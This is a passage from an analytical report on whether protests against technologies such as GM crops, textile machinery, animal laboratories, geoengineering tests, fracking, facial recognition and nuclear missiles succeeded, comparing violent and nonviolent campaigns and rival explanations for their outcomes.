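The best-known test of the tougher law came from Colmar, in Alsace. In August 2010 about 60 activists uprooted 70 modified vines belonging to INRA, the public agricultural research institute. A court gave most of them two-month suspended sentences and ordered them to pay INRA €57,000, about a tenth of what it had asked for. In May 2014 an appeal court cleared 54 activists of destroying the crop. It ruled that the ministry should never have authorised the trial, because INRA had asserted that the vines were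 harmless without supplying the required data, though it did not accept that the activists had acted out of necessity. Twelve research bodies and universities protested that the law no longer protected their experiments (Gray, *French research 'concern' as court dismisses case against GM-activists*).

Their alarm was premature, as France's highest criminal court partly annulled the acquittal in May 2015 because the appeal judges had not justified it properly (Noisette, 2015, *FRANCE*). In June 2019 a court in Nancy found the activists guilty but imposed no penalty (Noisette, 2019, *Vigne OGM*). France ended up with a stricter law that its courts applied leniently in this case.

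English activists fared better because they could often choose a jury. In 1999, 28 people from Greenpeace, including its British director, Peter Melchett, destroyed a maize trial at Lyng in Norfolk. A jury cleared them of criminal damage in 2000, after a second trial. Greenpeace gained most from the case, which drew more coverage than any other British crop raid. Other activists gained some legal protection, because prosecutors became reluctant to claim more than £5,000 of damage, the level above which defendants could choose a jury. Campaigners insisted that they had caused more.

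The Lyng verdict did not change policy, and the farm-scale trials ran until 2003. It was also not a reliable measure of public approval. Scottish courts, which tried such cases without juries, convicted crop-pullers six times between July 2002 and March 2003. The wife of one man acquitted over Lyng was convicted in Aberdeen for a similar raid.

### Golden Rice and gene-edited crops

In August 2013, about 400 protesters in the Philippines pushed past 30 police officers and uprooted a trial plot of Golden Rice in 15 minutes, according to Inquirer's *Irri exec*. Public institutions had developed the rice to improve nutrition by adding beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. GRAIN's *GM crops are no solution to malnutrition!* (2013) defended the raid as a way to keep modified genes out of Asia's main food crop.

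The raid did little damage to the project. ISAAA's *NAST Philippines' Statement on the Golden Rice Multiloc Trial Destruction* (2013) reported that the plot was one of 13 and that researchers had already finished work at nine. Seven months later, the developers were still asking regulators whether the lost data mattered. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021, but a court set the project back by revoking the permit in April 2024. Work on the crop continued even after that. ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026), despite its title, describes a successful pilot harvest of Malusog Rice, the local name for Golden Rice.

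Italian trials were smaller and easier to destroy. In May 2024, after two decades in which Italy had in effect banned such tests, the University of Milan planted 200 seedlings of a risotto rice that its scientists had edited to resist a fungus. Vandals destroyed them in June. That didn't deter the University of Verona from planting gene-edited Chardonnay vines that autumn, but vandals destroyed those in February 2025. *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research*, a statement by Öko-Progressives Netzwerk, a German association that supports the technology, complains that opponents demand evidence from field trials and then sabotage them.

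### Public debate or lost evidence?

The crop-pullers said they had no other way to make governments listen. Bové promised to turn the courts into "a debating chamber on GMOs", and some French judges allowed molecular biologists to argue about safety as defence witnesses. The activists' claim has support outside the movement. *Disentrenching experiment* (Bonneuil, Joly and Marris, 2008) traces how French field trials changed from a scientific matter, closed to outsiders, into one that scientists had to negotiate with the public. After activists destroyed several trials in August 2001, the environment minister called for a debate on open-air tests, and the government held one the following February.

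The raids did not start the wider French argument, since the "mad soya" headline appeared in November 1996, before anyone had pulled up a French trial. They also ended one of the more serious attempts at compromise. After earlier attacks on its crops, INRA let a group that included opponents of modified crops help design and supervise the Colmar vine trial, but activists uprooted it anyway. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, a paper about that experiment, concedes that no amount of consultation will satisfy everyone.

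Secret raids are less likely than public ones to have opened a debate. British night raiders mostly stayed anonymous and drew little coverage. In 2008 vandals destroyed 400 potato plants in a publicly funded trial by scientists at Leeds, who were trying to control a pest without pesticide. The scientists abandoned the trial. *Vandalism of GM crop puts British academic freedom under threat* (Atkinson, 2008) reports that an organic farmer who disagreed with genetic modification called the raid "an affront to democracy".

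Researchers are right that evidence was lost when protesters destroyed crop trials, but the amount varied greatly. Golden Rice lost one of 13 plots, and most of Britain's farm-scale trials survived. But small public projects, such as those in Leeds and Italy, could lose everything in one night.

Some trials that survived produced results that helped opponents of the crops. Britain's farm-scale trials found that modified beet and spring oilseed rape left less food for wildlife than ordinary varieties, and the government declined to support growing either. In 2012 campaigners threatened to "decontaminate" a wheat trial at Rothamsted, a research centre north of London. Its scientists had modified the wheat to give off a scent that repelled aphids in the laboratory, as *How to eat an idea* explains. The scientists appealed publicly to be allowed to finish, and police kept the protesters out.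 In the field, the wheat did not repel aphids. If campaigners had destroyed the trial, the laboratory result would have remained the best evidence about the crop.

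## What followed machine-breaking, arson and attacks on researchers?

French lawmakers responded to the crop raids with heavier penalties, as governments usually have when protesters used force. Some forceful campaigns still made gains, at least for a while. The table lists their immediate effects and the law or policy that followed.

| Campaign | Main tactics | Aim | Immediate effect | Law or policy afterwards |
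|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, England, 1811–1816 | Property destruction, some violence | Better pay, removal of some machines | Some employers briefly restored old rates | Death penalty for breaking stocking frames |
| Swing riots, England, 1830–1831 | Property destruction, threats | Higher wages, removal of threshing machines | Wages rose briefly and many machines disappeared | Mass trials, no limit on machines |
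| Huntingdon Life Sciences, 1999–2014 | Market pressure backed by property destruction and violence | Closure of an animal-testing company | Banks, insurers and brokers withdrew | New criminal laws in Britain and the United States |
| Cambridge primate laboratory, to 2004 | Planning objections, fear of disruption | Stop construction | The university gave up the project | No general restriction |
| Oxford animal laboratory, 2004–2008 | Marches, intimidation of builders, arson | Stop construction | Work stopped for 16 months | Court limits on protest |
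| Earth Liberation Front, mainly 1996–2005 | Property destruction | Make harm to nature unprofitable | Heavy losses for owners | Long prison sentences |
| Theodore Kaczynski, 1978–1995 | Violence | End industrial society | Three deaths, publication of his essay | Life sentence |
| Phone mast fires, 2020 | Property destruction | Stop 5G mobile networks | Local loss of service | Prison sentences, networks still expanded |

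### The Luddites and the death penalty

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery and signed their threats with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The first Luddites, in Nottinghamshire, were fighting mainly over pay and how machines were used, rather than against new technology. Most stocking knitters there rented their frames, and hosiers, the merchants who controlled the trade, paid them by the piece. As demand fell, hosiers cut rates. Some also used wide frames to make cheap stockings from flat cloth, which took much less skill. Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, notes that wide frames had long produced other goods without dispute. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, Luddites wanted to remove particular machines, including shearing frames and steam looms.

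In March 1811 a crowd broke fifty stocking frames in the village of Arnold, and more attacks followed. On 26 March the hosiers of Nottingham condemned the attacks but recommended that the trade pay the old rates for properly made stockings. Frame-breaking had won a concession within weeks, but the hosiers were not bound to keep it. The agreement seems to have held through the summer, then collapsed as trade worsened and wide frames spread.

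Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, calls this method "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters were scattered across many villages, which made it hard for them to organise a strike and hard for a hosier to guard the frames. Employers elsewhere feared the same tactic. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think owners could cut miners' wages without risking the destruction of the mines.

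The government responded to the Luddites with 12,000 troops, a larger force than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Breaking a frame had been punishable by transportation to a penal colony. *The Frame Breaking Act* of March 1812 raised the penalty to death, and also punished people who failed to report damage to a frame in their home. According to Hansard, one member warned in the Commons that the only certainty about such a law was that it might take lives without preventing any offences. The worst of the unrest soon passed, but the law may not have been the reason. In June 1812 the government also withdrew the wartime trade restrictions that had helped cause the slump, and scattered attacks continued until 1816.

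The knitters' committee also lobbied for more than five months for a bill to regulate pay and ban the cheap stockings. The House of Lords rejected it in one afternoon in July 1812. The Earl of Lauderdale argued that employers would dismiss workers rather than pay them a minimum wage in slack times. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, said that the less Parliament meddled with trade, the more trade would prosper.

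Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints four speeches, none of which mentions frame-breaking. The speakers objected on economic grounds, and Lord Holland, from the opposition, agreed with the government. With political elites in agreement, the bill would probably have failed even without the frame-breaking.

### Did the Swing riots hold back threshing machines?

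The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties. Farm labourers sent letters signed "Captain Swing", burned farm property, demanded higher wages and broke threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines caused the unrest in *Rage against the Machines*. They located machines through newspaper advertisements and farming surveys and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in those with one. Because farmers who feared riots might have avoided buying machines, which would distort the comparison, Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only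 for wheat, which British farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with less clay had more machines and more riots in 1830, but no more unrest in earlier decades.

This is good evidence that machines provoked riots, but it doesn't show that riots then kept machines away, because the data on machines end in 1830.

The case that the riots held machines back rests on historians' judgement. Hobsbawm thought the labourers' attacks were the most effective of all machine-breaking, because threshing machines did not return on anything like their old scale. But he could not say how much of this was due to the rioters, since many employers disliked the machines too. Around Hindon in Wiltshire, some farmers left their machines out for the crowd to destroy. Magistrates in many places advised farmers to stop using them, until Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, told the magistrates that the law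 protected machines like any other property. Early machines were also expensive and unreliable, so the rioters may have succeeded partly because the owners did not much want them.

After the Swing riots, farmers soon took back the wage rises, and no law restricted the machines. Courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities executed 19 people and transported 481 to Australia, according to *Captain Swing* (Randall, 2009), a review of research on the riots. Hobsbawm and Rudé thought that no other British protest movement of the kind had been punished so heavily.

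### Did the riots help to bring political reform?

The riots may have had a larger effect on Parliament than on farming. The Great Reform Act of 1832 gave seats to growing industrial cities and extended the vote to more property owners. In March 1831 the bill passed a Commons vote by 302 to 301, and the election that spring was in effect a referendum on it. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency and compared the results of the 1830 and 1831 elections. Constituencies with more riots nearby shifted further towards pro-reform politicians. In their basic estimate, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains.

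Something else, such as local hardship, might have caused both the riots and the votes. Aidt and Franck therefore used each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the unrest started, to isolate the rioting that spread along the roads. Their estimates were then two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole swing. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, attributes the gap between the two sets of estimates to the assumption that each extra riot had the same effect everywhere. He concludes that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill, or that fear of revolution drove the votes. The riots and votes are still associated, but the size and cause of the association are in doubt.

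Even on the more generous reading, the rioters gained little. The reform raised the share of the English population that could vote from 2–3 percent to 4–6 percent, but farm labourers were not among the new voters. The Whig government that passed the reform had suppressed the riots. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher, which hurt the same labourers.

### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

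Modern campaigners against animal experiments learned to attack a company's business partners. Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms at laboratories in England and New Jersey. In 1997 a television documentary showed its staff hitting beagles. Two years later, activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to shut the company down.

SHAC concentrated on the firms that lent to Huntingdon, insured it, traded its shares or bought its services. Much of the campaign was ordinary market pressure through demonstrations, letters and phone calls. But some supporters made threats and damaged homes and cars, so recipients could take even a polite letter as a warning. In February 2001 three masked men beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, with clubs outside his home.

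Huntingdon's business partners left quickly. The Royal Bank of Scotland stopped lending to the company at the start of 2001, and stockbrokers stopped trading its shares. Its insurance broker, Marsh, withdrew in 2002 and its auditor, Deloitte, in 2003. None of these firms depended on Huntingdon, so dropping one small client did them less harm than months of harassment would have. In September 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company on the day trading was due to start.

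Huntingdon survived because others replaced the firms that left. The American investment bank Stephens refinanced its debt. The Bank of England provided a bank account and the British government provided insurance, neither of which a company of its size would normally expect. Huntingdon's owners moved the parent company to the United States, where small shareholders could more easily stay anonymous. Drug companies also kept ordering tests, because regulators required animal data before allowing trials in people. SHAC closed in 2014, and Huntingdon merged with another company in 2015 to form Envigo.

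Both governments then made the campaign's most effective method a crime. Britain's Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 allowed up to five years in prison for using unlawful acts, or threats of them, to make people break off contracts with an animal research organisation. The American Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 strengthened a 1992 law and extended it to threats against people and companies connected with an animal business. Five activists challenged the American law on free speech grounds, but an appeal court dismissed their case in 2014 because they could not show that the law put them at risk.

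Prosecutors convicted SHAC's leaders without using the new laws. In March 2006 an American jury convicted six activists and the organisation itself under the 1992 law. In 2009 a British court jailed seven people for conspiracy to blackmail, with sentences of up to 11 years. The campaign's decline therefore owed much to investigation and imprisonment under existing law, and it is hard to tell how much the new offences added.

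Smaller targets were easier to defeat. In 2005, a family farm in Staffordshire announced that it would stop breeding guinea pigs for laboratories after years of attacks, during which activists stole a relative's body from a churchyard. In 2006, Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up experiments on primates after harassment at his home. These retreats did not reduce animal research overall. In Britain, the number of procedures rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to about 3.7 million in 2008, largely because scientists were breeding more genetically modified mice.

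### Why Cambridge gave up and Oxford built

Two British universities planned new animal laboratories in the same years, when the Huntingdon campaign was fresh in people's minds. Cambridge wanted a centre for brain research on primates on the edge of the city. The local council refused planning permission, partly because the police expected protests there to endanger the public and disrupt traffic. After a public inquiry, the inspector also recommended refusal, but the deputy prime minister, John Prescott, overruled him in November 2003 on grounds of national importance. Two months later Cambridge abandoned the centre, saying that delay and security had raised its cost from about £24 million to more than £32 million.

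Oxford's laboratory was already under construction when the campaign against it peaked. In July 2004 the main building contractor withdrew after activists had targeted its parent company's shareholders, and work stopped for 16 months. The university obtained a High Court injunction that restricted where and how people could protest, and the government promised support. Building resumed in late 2005 with a contractor whose name the university kept secret. Activists set fire to a college boathouse. A sixteen-year-old, Laurie Pycroft, founded Pro-Test, a group that marched in favour of the laboratory. The building opened in 2008.

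At Cambridge, opponents used a legal process, the planning inquiry, before construction began, and fear of disorder gave planners a reason to refuse permission. The university could still withdraw without losing much. Oxford had more to lose because it already had permission, a partly built laboratory and a plan to bring animals from several older buildings into one place. Opponents of nuclear power likewise did better against a first reactor than against an established industry. Comparing Cambridge with Oxford can't isolate the role of violence, since both universities faced intimidation. Cambridge's decision also didn't stop its existing primate research.

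### Arson, bombs and phone masts

The Earth Liberation Front was a loose network of American activists who burned property to make environmental damage unprofitable. Its best-known fire, at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in October 1998, caused about $12 million of damage, but the resort opened its disputed expansion little more than a year later. The network also burned offices at Michigan State University in 1999 over research on genetically modified crops, and in 2001 it destroyed much of a horticulture centre at the University of Washington, which the university rebuilt. The scientist targeted there bred poplars but was not growing genetically modified trees, and the fire also ruined the work of other researchers with no connection to him.

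Federal agents began arresting the network's core members in December 2005 and eventually arrested many of them. At sentencing in 2007, a judge treated some of the arsons as terrorism, and the longest sentence was 13 years. The arsonists had targeted genetically modified crops while European supermarkets were removing products containing them from their shelves, but no American restriction on the crops followed the fires.

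Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician, wanted to end industrial society. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted 16 bombs that killed three people and injured 23, among them academics and computer shop owners. He promised to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his 35,000-word essay against technology, and *The Washington Post* did so in September 1995. The essay got him the attention he wanted, but his brother recognised the ideas and told the FBI, which led to his capture and a life sentence. No industry or government could meet his demand, and none changed a technology policy because of it.

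In April 2020 people in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts after a false rumour spread that 5G signals caused or worsened Covid-19. Similar fires followed in the Netherlands and elsewhere. One of the masts burned in Britain served a temporary hospital for Covid patients, and people harassed telephone engineers in the street. Courts imprisoned some arsonists, and mobile companies kept building. Ministers in England later relaxed the planning rules for taller masts, but they had proposed this before the fires, which neither prompted nor prevented the change. In July 2020 Britain ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from its 5G networks on national security grounds.

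### What the partial successes share

Force achieved most when it threatened people who could easily comply. A bank could drop Huntingdon, a farmer could return to hand threshing, and a contractor could find another building to work on. These people often had no strong view about the technology. British supermarkets were in a similar position, since they could remove genetically modified ingredients at little expense, but they were threatened with lost sales rather than damage or injury.

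Attacks had a lasting effect only if nobody replaced those who gave way. Huntingdon found other finance and had a government willing to act as its banker and insurer. The guinea pig farm and the individual scientist had no such protection, and one family or person could end the dispute by stopping the work. The Lemóniz plant in Spain was also a single site that depended on a few engineers, though its permanent closure needed a change of government. Attackers fared worse against a national network or a whole economic system. Phone companies had thousands of other masts, and Kaczynski's victims had no power to end industrial society.

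Force may have more influence than visible retreats suggest, because some people avoid a target before anyone attacks it. Hobsbawm reports that fear of Norwich's weavers is supposed to have kept machines out of the city. Some young scientists may likewise have avoided animal research, and some banks may never have considered lending to a laboratory. Nobody has counted such decisions for these campaigns. Any such decisions would also be private choices, which people can reverse when the danger passes. Shearmen in Wiltshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, delayed mechanisation by attacking mills in 1802, but by 1816 petitioners were complaining that the machines in Trowbridge were increasing every day.

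None of the campaigns in the table won a lasting legal restriction on the technology it attacked. Silk weavers in Spitalfields, in east London, had earlier come closer to a lasting rule. They rioted and cut cloth from looms in the 1760s, and from 1773 Parliament let magistrates fix their wages, under Acts that lasted until 1824. Hobsbawm thinks the weavers clearly benefited from their riots, and notes that many employers wanted to keep the Acts because they brought peace to the district. The weavers had asked for a regulated wage, which their employers could accept, and the state was still fairly neutral in labour disputes. By 1812, when the knitters asked for something similar, no party in the House of Lords was still willing to defend it.

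## Where else has nonviolent opposition stopped or limited a technology?

Most campaigns against other technologies have avoided force, and their results vary just as widely. The nuclear and crop cases suggest that opponents do best before a technology has an industry behind it, when politicians disagree about it, and when someone with the power to reject it loses little by doing so. Disputes over geoengineering, fracking, facial recognition and nuclear weapons test that pattern.

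### Two geoengineering experiments that never flew

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Two university teams planned small outdoor tests of equipment for this, but neither took place.

The British project, SPICE, cost £1.6 million. One small part of it was a test, planned for October 2011 at an air base in Norfolk, that would pump about two bathtubs of water through a hose to a balloon a kilometre up. The team postponed the test that September. Brumfiel (2011) reported in *SPICE put on ice* that the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, credited its own open letter to the climate minister. The lead scientist, Matthew Watson, credited an ethical advisory group, which worried that the team had not talked enough to environmental groups before announcing the test. Watson's account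 fits the dates better, because Harrison puts the postponement and the letter on the same day, with the letter second. But Harrison also thinks the organisers expected such opposition and postponed partly for that reason.

Watson's team cancelled the SPICE balloon test in May 2012. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), he gave reasons besides the patent dispute that people usually cite. No international rules for such research existed, and he personally thought the test premature. Settling these matters would also take so long that the results would lose most of their value, so postponing the test amounted to cancelling it. His colleague Hugh Hunt said that the research council funding SPICE had never given the go-ahead and that the team was tired of waiting. Delay was enough to stop a test that depended on a short research grant,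 although most West German reactors survived years of it.

SCoPEx, the Harvard experiment, has a clearer link to protest. Its first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the balloon without releasing any particles. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Saami Council objected that the technology carried catastrophic risks and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company due to launch the balloon, withdrew within weeks. The Harvard Crimson (2021) reported that the company still thought the project fitted its mission, but decided against the flight after talks with experts, stakeholders and Harvard's advisory board. Like the banks that dropped Huntingdon Life Sciences, the company had almost nothing to lose by withdrawing,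 though nobody had threatened it.

The SCoPEx team considered moving its test flight from Sweden to the United States, but no flight followed. *An Update on SCoPEx* (Shaw and Stock) reports that the team suspended work in August 2023 and that the principal investigator, Frank Keutsch, gave up the experiment in March 2024. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of field tests to environmentalist and Indigenous opposition. That explanation is convincing for the Swedish flight but less so for the whole project, which lasted three more years. By then David Keith, who had started SCoPEx with Keutsch, had moved to the University of Chicago. Mezha (2024) mentions media scrutiny and the difficulty of answering the advisory committee's calls for formal public engagement. The protest contributed to both problems.

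Research continued after both cancellations. Most of SPICE went on in laboratories and on computers, and Harvard kept its solar geoengineering programme. The restraint applied mainly to universities. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released a few grams of sulphur from balloons in Mexico, and the Mexican government then announced a ban.

Such a cancellation can happen without a large campaign. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped University of Washington scientists from spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, a test related to brightening clouds. The city's own consultants had found no measurable health risk, but councillors objected mainly that the scientists had told them too little beforehand.

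### Fracking in New York

Fracking breaks open shale rock with high-pressure fluid to release the oil or gas inside. New York's opponents benefited from a pause in permits that began before most of them had organised. In 2008 the legislature passed a bill to adapt the state's well-spacing rules to the new drilling, by 135 votes to 7 in one chamber and 45 to 16 in the other. Governor David Paterson signed it but ordered a new environmental review, and the state issued no permits for large-scale fracking while the review went on. Opponents then only had to defend a pause that companies needed to end.

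Towns then added their own restrictions. In Dryden, a small farming town, residents collected "enough signatures to win an election", a phrase quoted in *No Fracking Way* (Cecot, 2019). The town board, with members from both parties, voted unanimously to ban fracking in August 2011, and a gas company sued within six weeks. The state's highest court sided with the town in June 2014. According to *Wallach v. Town of Dryden and Local Control of Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014), the ruling also vindicated the bans and moratoria of 179 other municipalities.

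Cecot studied which New York towns restricted fracking between 2010 and 2013. Towns that depended on private wells, or that used a lot of water for livestock, were more likely to ban it. Towns with a history of drilling were less likely to restrict it, and Heintzelman also found that existing wells made restrictions less likely. This matches the nuclear evidence that an established industry is harder to dislodge, although people who had lived with drilling may simply have feared it less. The best predictor of a moratorium, by contrast, was the county's recycling rate, so Cecot suspects that some moratoria were symbolic.

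Governor Andrew Cuomo banned fracking across New York State in December 2014, citing a health department report. Wilber (2014), in *Cuomo's choice to ban fracking driven by science, politics*, attributed the decision to both science and politics. Cuomo had a clear political motive, because three months earlier Zephyr Teachout, who opposed fracking, had won about a third of the vote against him in the Democratic primary.

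The environment commissioner, Joseph Martens, gave further reasons for the ban: local restrictions and proposed state limits would leave only 37 percent of New York's part of the Marcellus Shale open to drilling, gas prices had fallen, and companies were losing interest. His first point is direct evidence that the towns' bans influenced the state's. The law firm Barclay Damon objected in *NYS Ban on Hydraulic Fracturing* that 37 percent was still a vast area and that polls were evenly split. Low gas prices are the strongest rival explanation for the ban, since they lowered its economic cost.

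Opponents of fracking did worse where, unlike in New York, drilling was already under way. Pennsylvania, on the same shale, already had thousands of wells and adopted no statewide ban. In California, Governor Jerry Brown signed a law that allowed fracking under certain conditions, National Geographic (2014) reported. Local bans also last only if higher levels of government accept them. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in their city in November 2014, and the state legislature took away that power the following May.

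### Fracking in France and England

The French case is a useful check on Kolb's argument because the state that had ignored the largest anti-nuclear crowds in Europe gave way on fracking in about six months. The government quietly issued permits for shale gas exploration in the south in March 2010. Residents learned of them that winter, mayors joined the campaign, and at least 10,000 people rallied in the small Ardèche town of Villeneuve-de-Berg in February 2011. Parliament banned fracking that summer.

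France's institutions had not become much more open since the 1970s. But politicians of both left and right had turned against the shale gas permits, a presidential election was less than a year away, and no company had started drilling under the permits. The strongest rival explanation is that France could easily do without the gas because it got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. That would also explain why politicians were so ready to listen. If so, the defeat of the French anti-nuclear movement may have made it easier for the movement against shale gas to win.

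In England, Lancashire County Council refused the company Cuadrilla permission to frack at Preston New Road in 2015, but a minister overruled the council the next year. Campaigners then turned to nonviolent disruption, locking themselves together at the site entrance and climbing onto lorries. In 2018 a judge jailed three of them, but the Court of Appeal freed them weeks later. The blockades slowed deliveries, but Cuadrilla drilled two wells and began fracking in October 2018.

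Earth tremors stopped the fracking at Preston New Road. After fracking caused tremors near Blackpool in 2011, the government introduced a rule that made operators pause at even very small ones. A magnitude 2.9 tremor shook the Preston New Road area in August 2019. Ministers announced a moratorium that November because a regulator had found that nobody could reliably predict such tremors, according to the UK government's *Government ends support for fracking*.

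This rival explanation is stronger than any in the other fracking cases, but politics may also have played a part. The government announced the moratorium six weeks before a general election, when Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens were all calling for a permanent ban. Fortune (2019) reported that a survey that June had found 35 percent of people against fracking and 15 percent in favour. Ministers also shelved a plan to make planning permission easier, which the tremors did not require them to do. Years of local refusals and disputes had also kept the industry small, and a halt would have cost far more if there had been hundreds of wells by 2019.

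The moratorium was a policy rather than a statute. A bill introduced in November 2026 aims to make the ban on fracking permanent (Holder, 2026, *Energy Independence Bill*). Two months earlier, however, ministers had refused to extend the ban to fracking that uses less fluid (Hayhurst, 2026, *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*).

### Bans on police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with those in a database, often of police mugshots. In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop the police and other city departments from using it, the first such ban in a large American city. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had won over supervisors through lobbying and testimony at hearings, without mass protest. The ban changed little for the police, who said they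 had stopped testing the software in 2017. Boston, Portland in Oregon, and Minneapolis had passed their own bans by early 2021.

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, mass demonstrations against police racism spread across the United States. Within weeks IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft halted sales of the technology to American police. But specialist companies, which supplied most police forces, kept selling it.

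The main explanation for the bans other than protest is evidence that facial recognition made errors. Researchers had shown that some programs misidentified women and people with darker skin more often, and Detroit police had wrongly arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, after a false match. Campaigners built their case on this evidence, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of their campaigns.

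Evidence and protest were apparently not enough in Detroit. The city had bought a facial recognition system for about $1 million in 2017, and its council extended the contract in September 2020, a few months after Williams's arrest became national news and while protests continued. Detroit's police already relied on the software, unlike San Francisco's. Detroit also had much more violent crime than San Francisco, which may have mattered as much as the money it had spent.

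Several governments soon loosened their bans. San Francisco amended its ban within months so that staff could use phones with face unlock. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 but, as murders rose, allowed its use in investigating violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia replaced a near-ban on local police use with a set of conditions, also in 2022. Bans that covered only one city's departments were also easy to get around. Officers in San Francisco, for example, asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

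### The Freeze campaign

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. It relied on signalling. Its largest event was a rally of about a million people in New York in June 1982, and Harrison counts several million petition signatures and successful referendums in nine states. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that autumn, and neither superpower adopted the proposal.

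Harrison argues that the campaign nevertheless changed President Reagan's approach. Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but he later told them "I'm with you". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should visit the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Reagan himself linked the idea to public pressure, which is the kind of evidence the public preference mechanism predicts.

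But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before the campaign, and voters did not force him to act. In 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a nuclear freeze.

The Soviet side influenced the timing at least as much. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and wanted to reduce the burden of military spending. In early 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on medium-range missiles also limit American missile defences, and the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. The campaign may have made an American president more willing to negotiate, but the treaty also required a Soviet leader who would accept the terms, which the campaign could not bring about.

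### Greenham Common

In 1979 NATO decided to place American medium-range missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own. Britain was to host 96 of them at Greenham Common, an air base in Berkshire. Women who had marched there from Cardiff set up a camp outside the base in September 1981. In December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around its nine-mile fence. Protesters also blockaded the gates, and some cut through the fence, a minor form of property destruction.

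The missiles arrived in November 1983. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives had won an election that June against a Labour Party that opposed them, and her government was united in supporting the deployment. The last missiles left in 1991 under the 1987 treaty. The protesters won in court in 1990, but too late to affect the missiles. Britain's highest court ruled that the by-laws used to prosecute them for entering the base were invalid because they infringed local people's ancient rights over the common.

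Defenders of the deployment argue that the treaty vindicated it, since the Soviet Union gave up its missiles only after NATO had installed its own, and that the protesters nearly deprived the West of its bargaining position. The protesters' best reply concerns the treaty's terms. Partly to calm European opinion, Reagan offered in November 1981 to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles, and many officials expected Moscow to refuse. Six years later that offer became the core of the treaty. If the protests helped prompt the offer, they influenced the treaty's terms, but not its timing or whether the missiles came to Greenham.

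The Netherlands is a better case for the movement. About 550,000 people marched in The Hague in October 1983, the governing coalition was divided, and the cabinet put off its decision on the missiles until late 1985. The treaty made the missiles unnecessary before the Dutch site could have received them. Protest and elite conflict delayed deployment, as they had delayed Dutch reactors, and that agreement between other governments made the result permanent.

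### What made some campaigns quick

| Case | Main tactic | Decision-maker | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Open letter | Research team and funder | Cancelled in 2012 | Patent dispute, lack of rules |
| SCoPEx | Open letters | Swedish launch company, then Harvard scientists | No flight, ended in 2024 | A founder's departure |
| Fracking, New York | Petitions, local bans | Towns, then governor | Ban in 2014 | Low gas prices |
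| Fracking, France | Rallies, mayors' opposition | Parliament | Ban in 2011 | Little need for gas |
| Fracking, England | Planning objections, blockades | National government | Moratorium in 2019 | Earth tremors |
| Facial recognition | Lobbying | City councils | Bans from 2019, some later loosened | Evidence of errors |
| Freeze campaign | Rallies, referendums | President and Congress | No freeze, arms treaty in 1987 | Gorbachev's policies |
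| Greenham Common | Camp, blockades | British government and NATO | Missiles arrived in 1983, left by 1991 | Superpower bargaining |

The quick successes came at an early stage, before anyone had spent much money. SCoPEx had a balloon but had never flown it, France had permits but no shale gas wells, and San Francisco's police were not using the software the city banned. Someone close to the project could also refuse it without asking the national government or, in France, press the government through its own members of parliament. These conditions made the technologies easy to stop even with modest protest, as Alameda shows, so a quick victory is weak evidence that the tactic was powerful.

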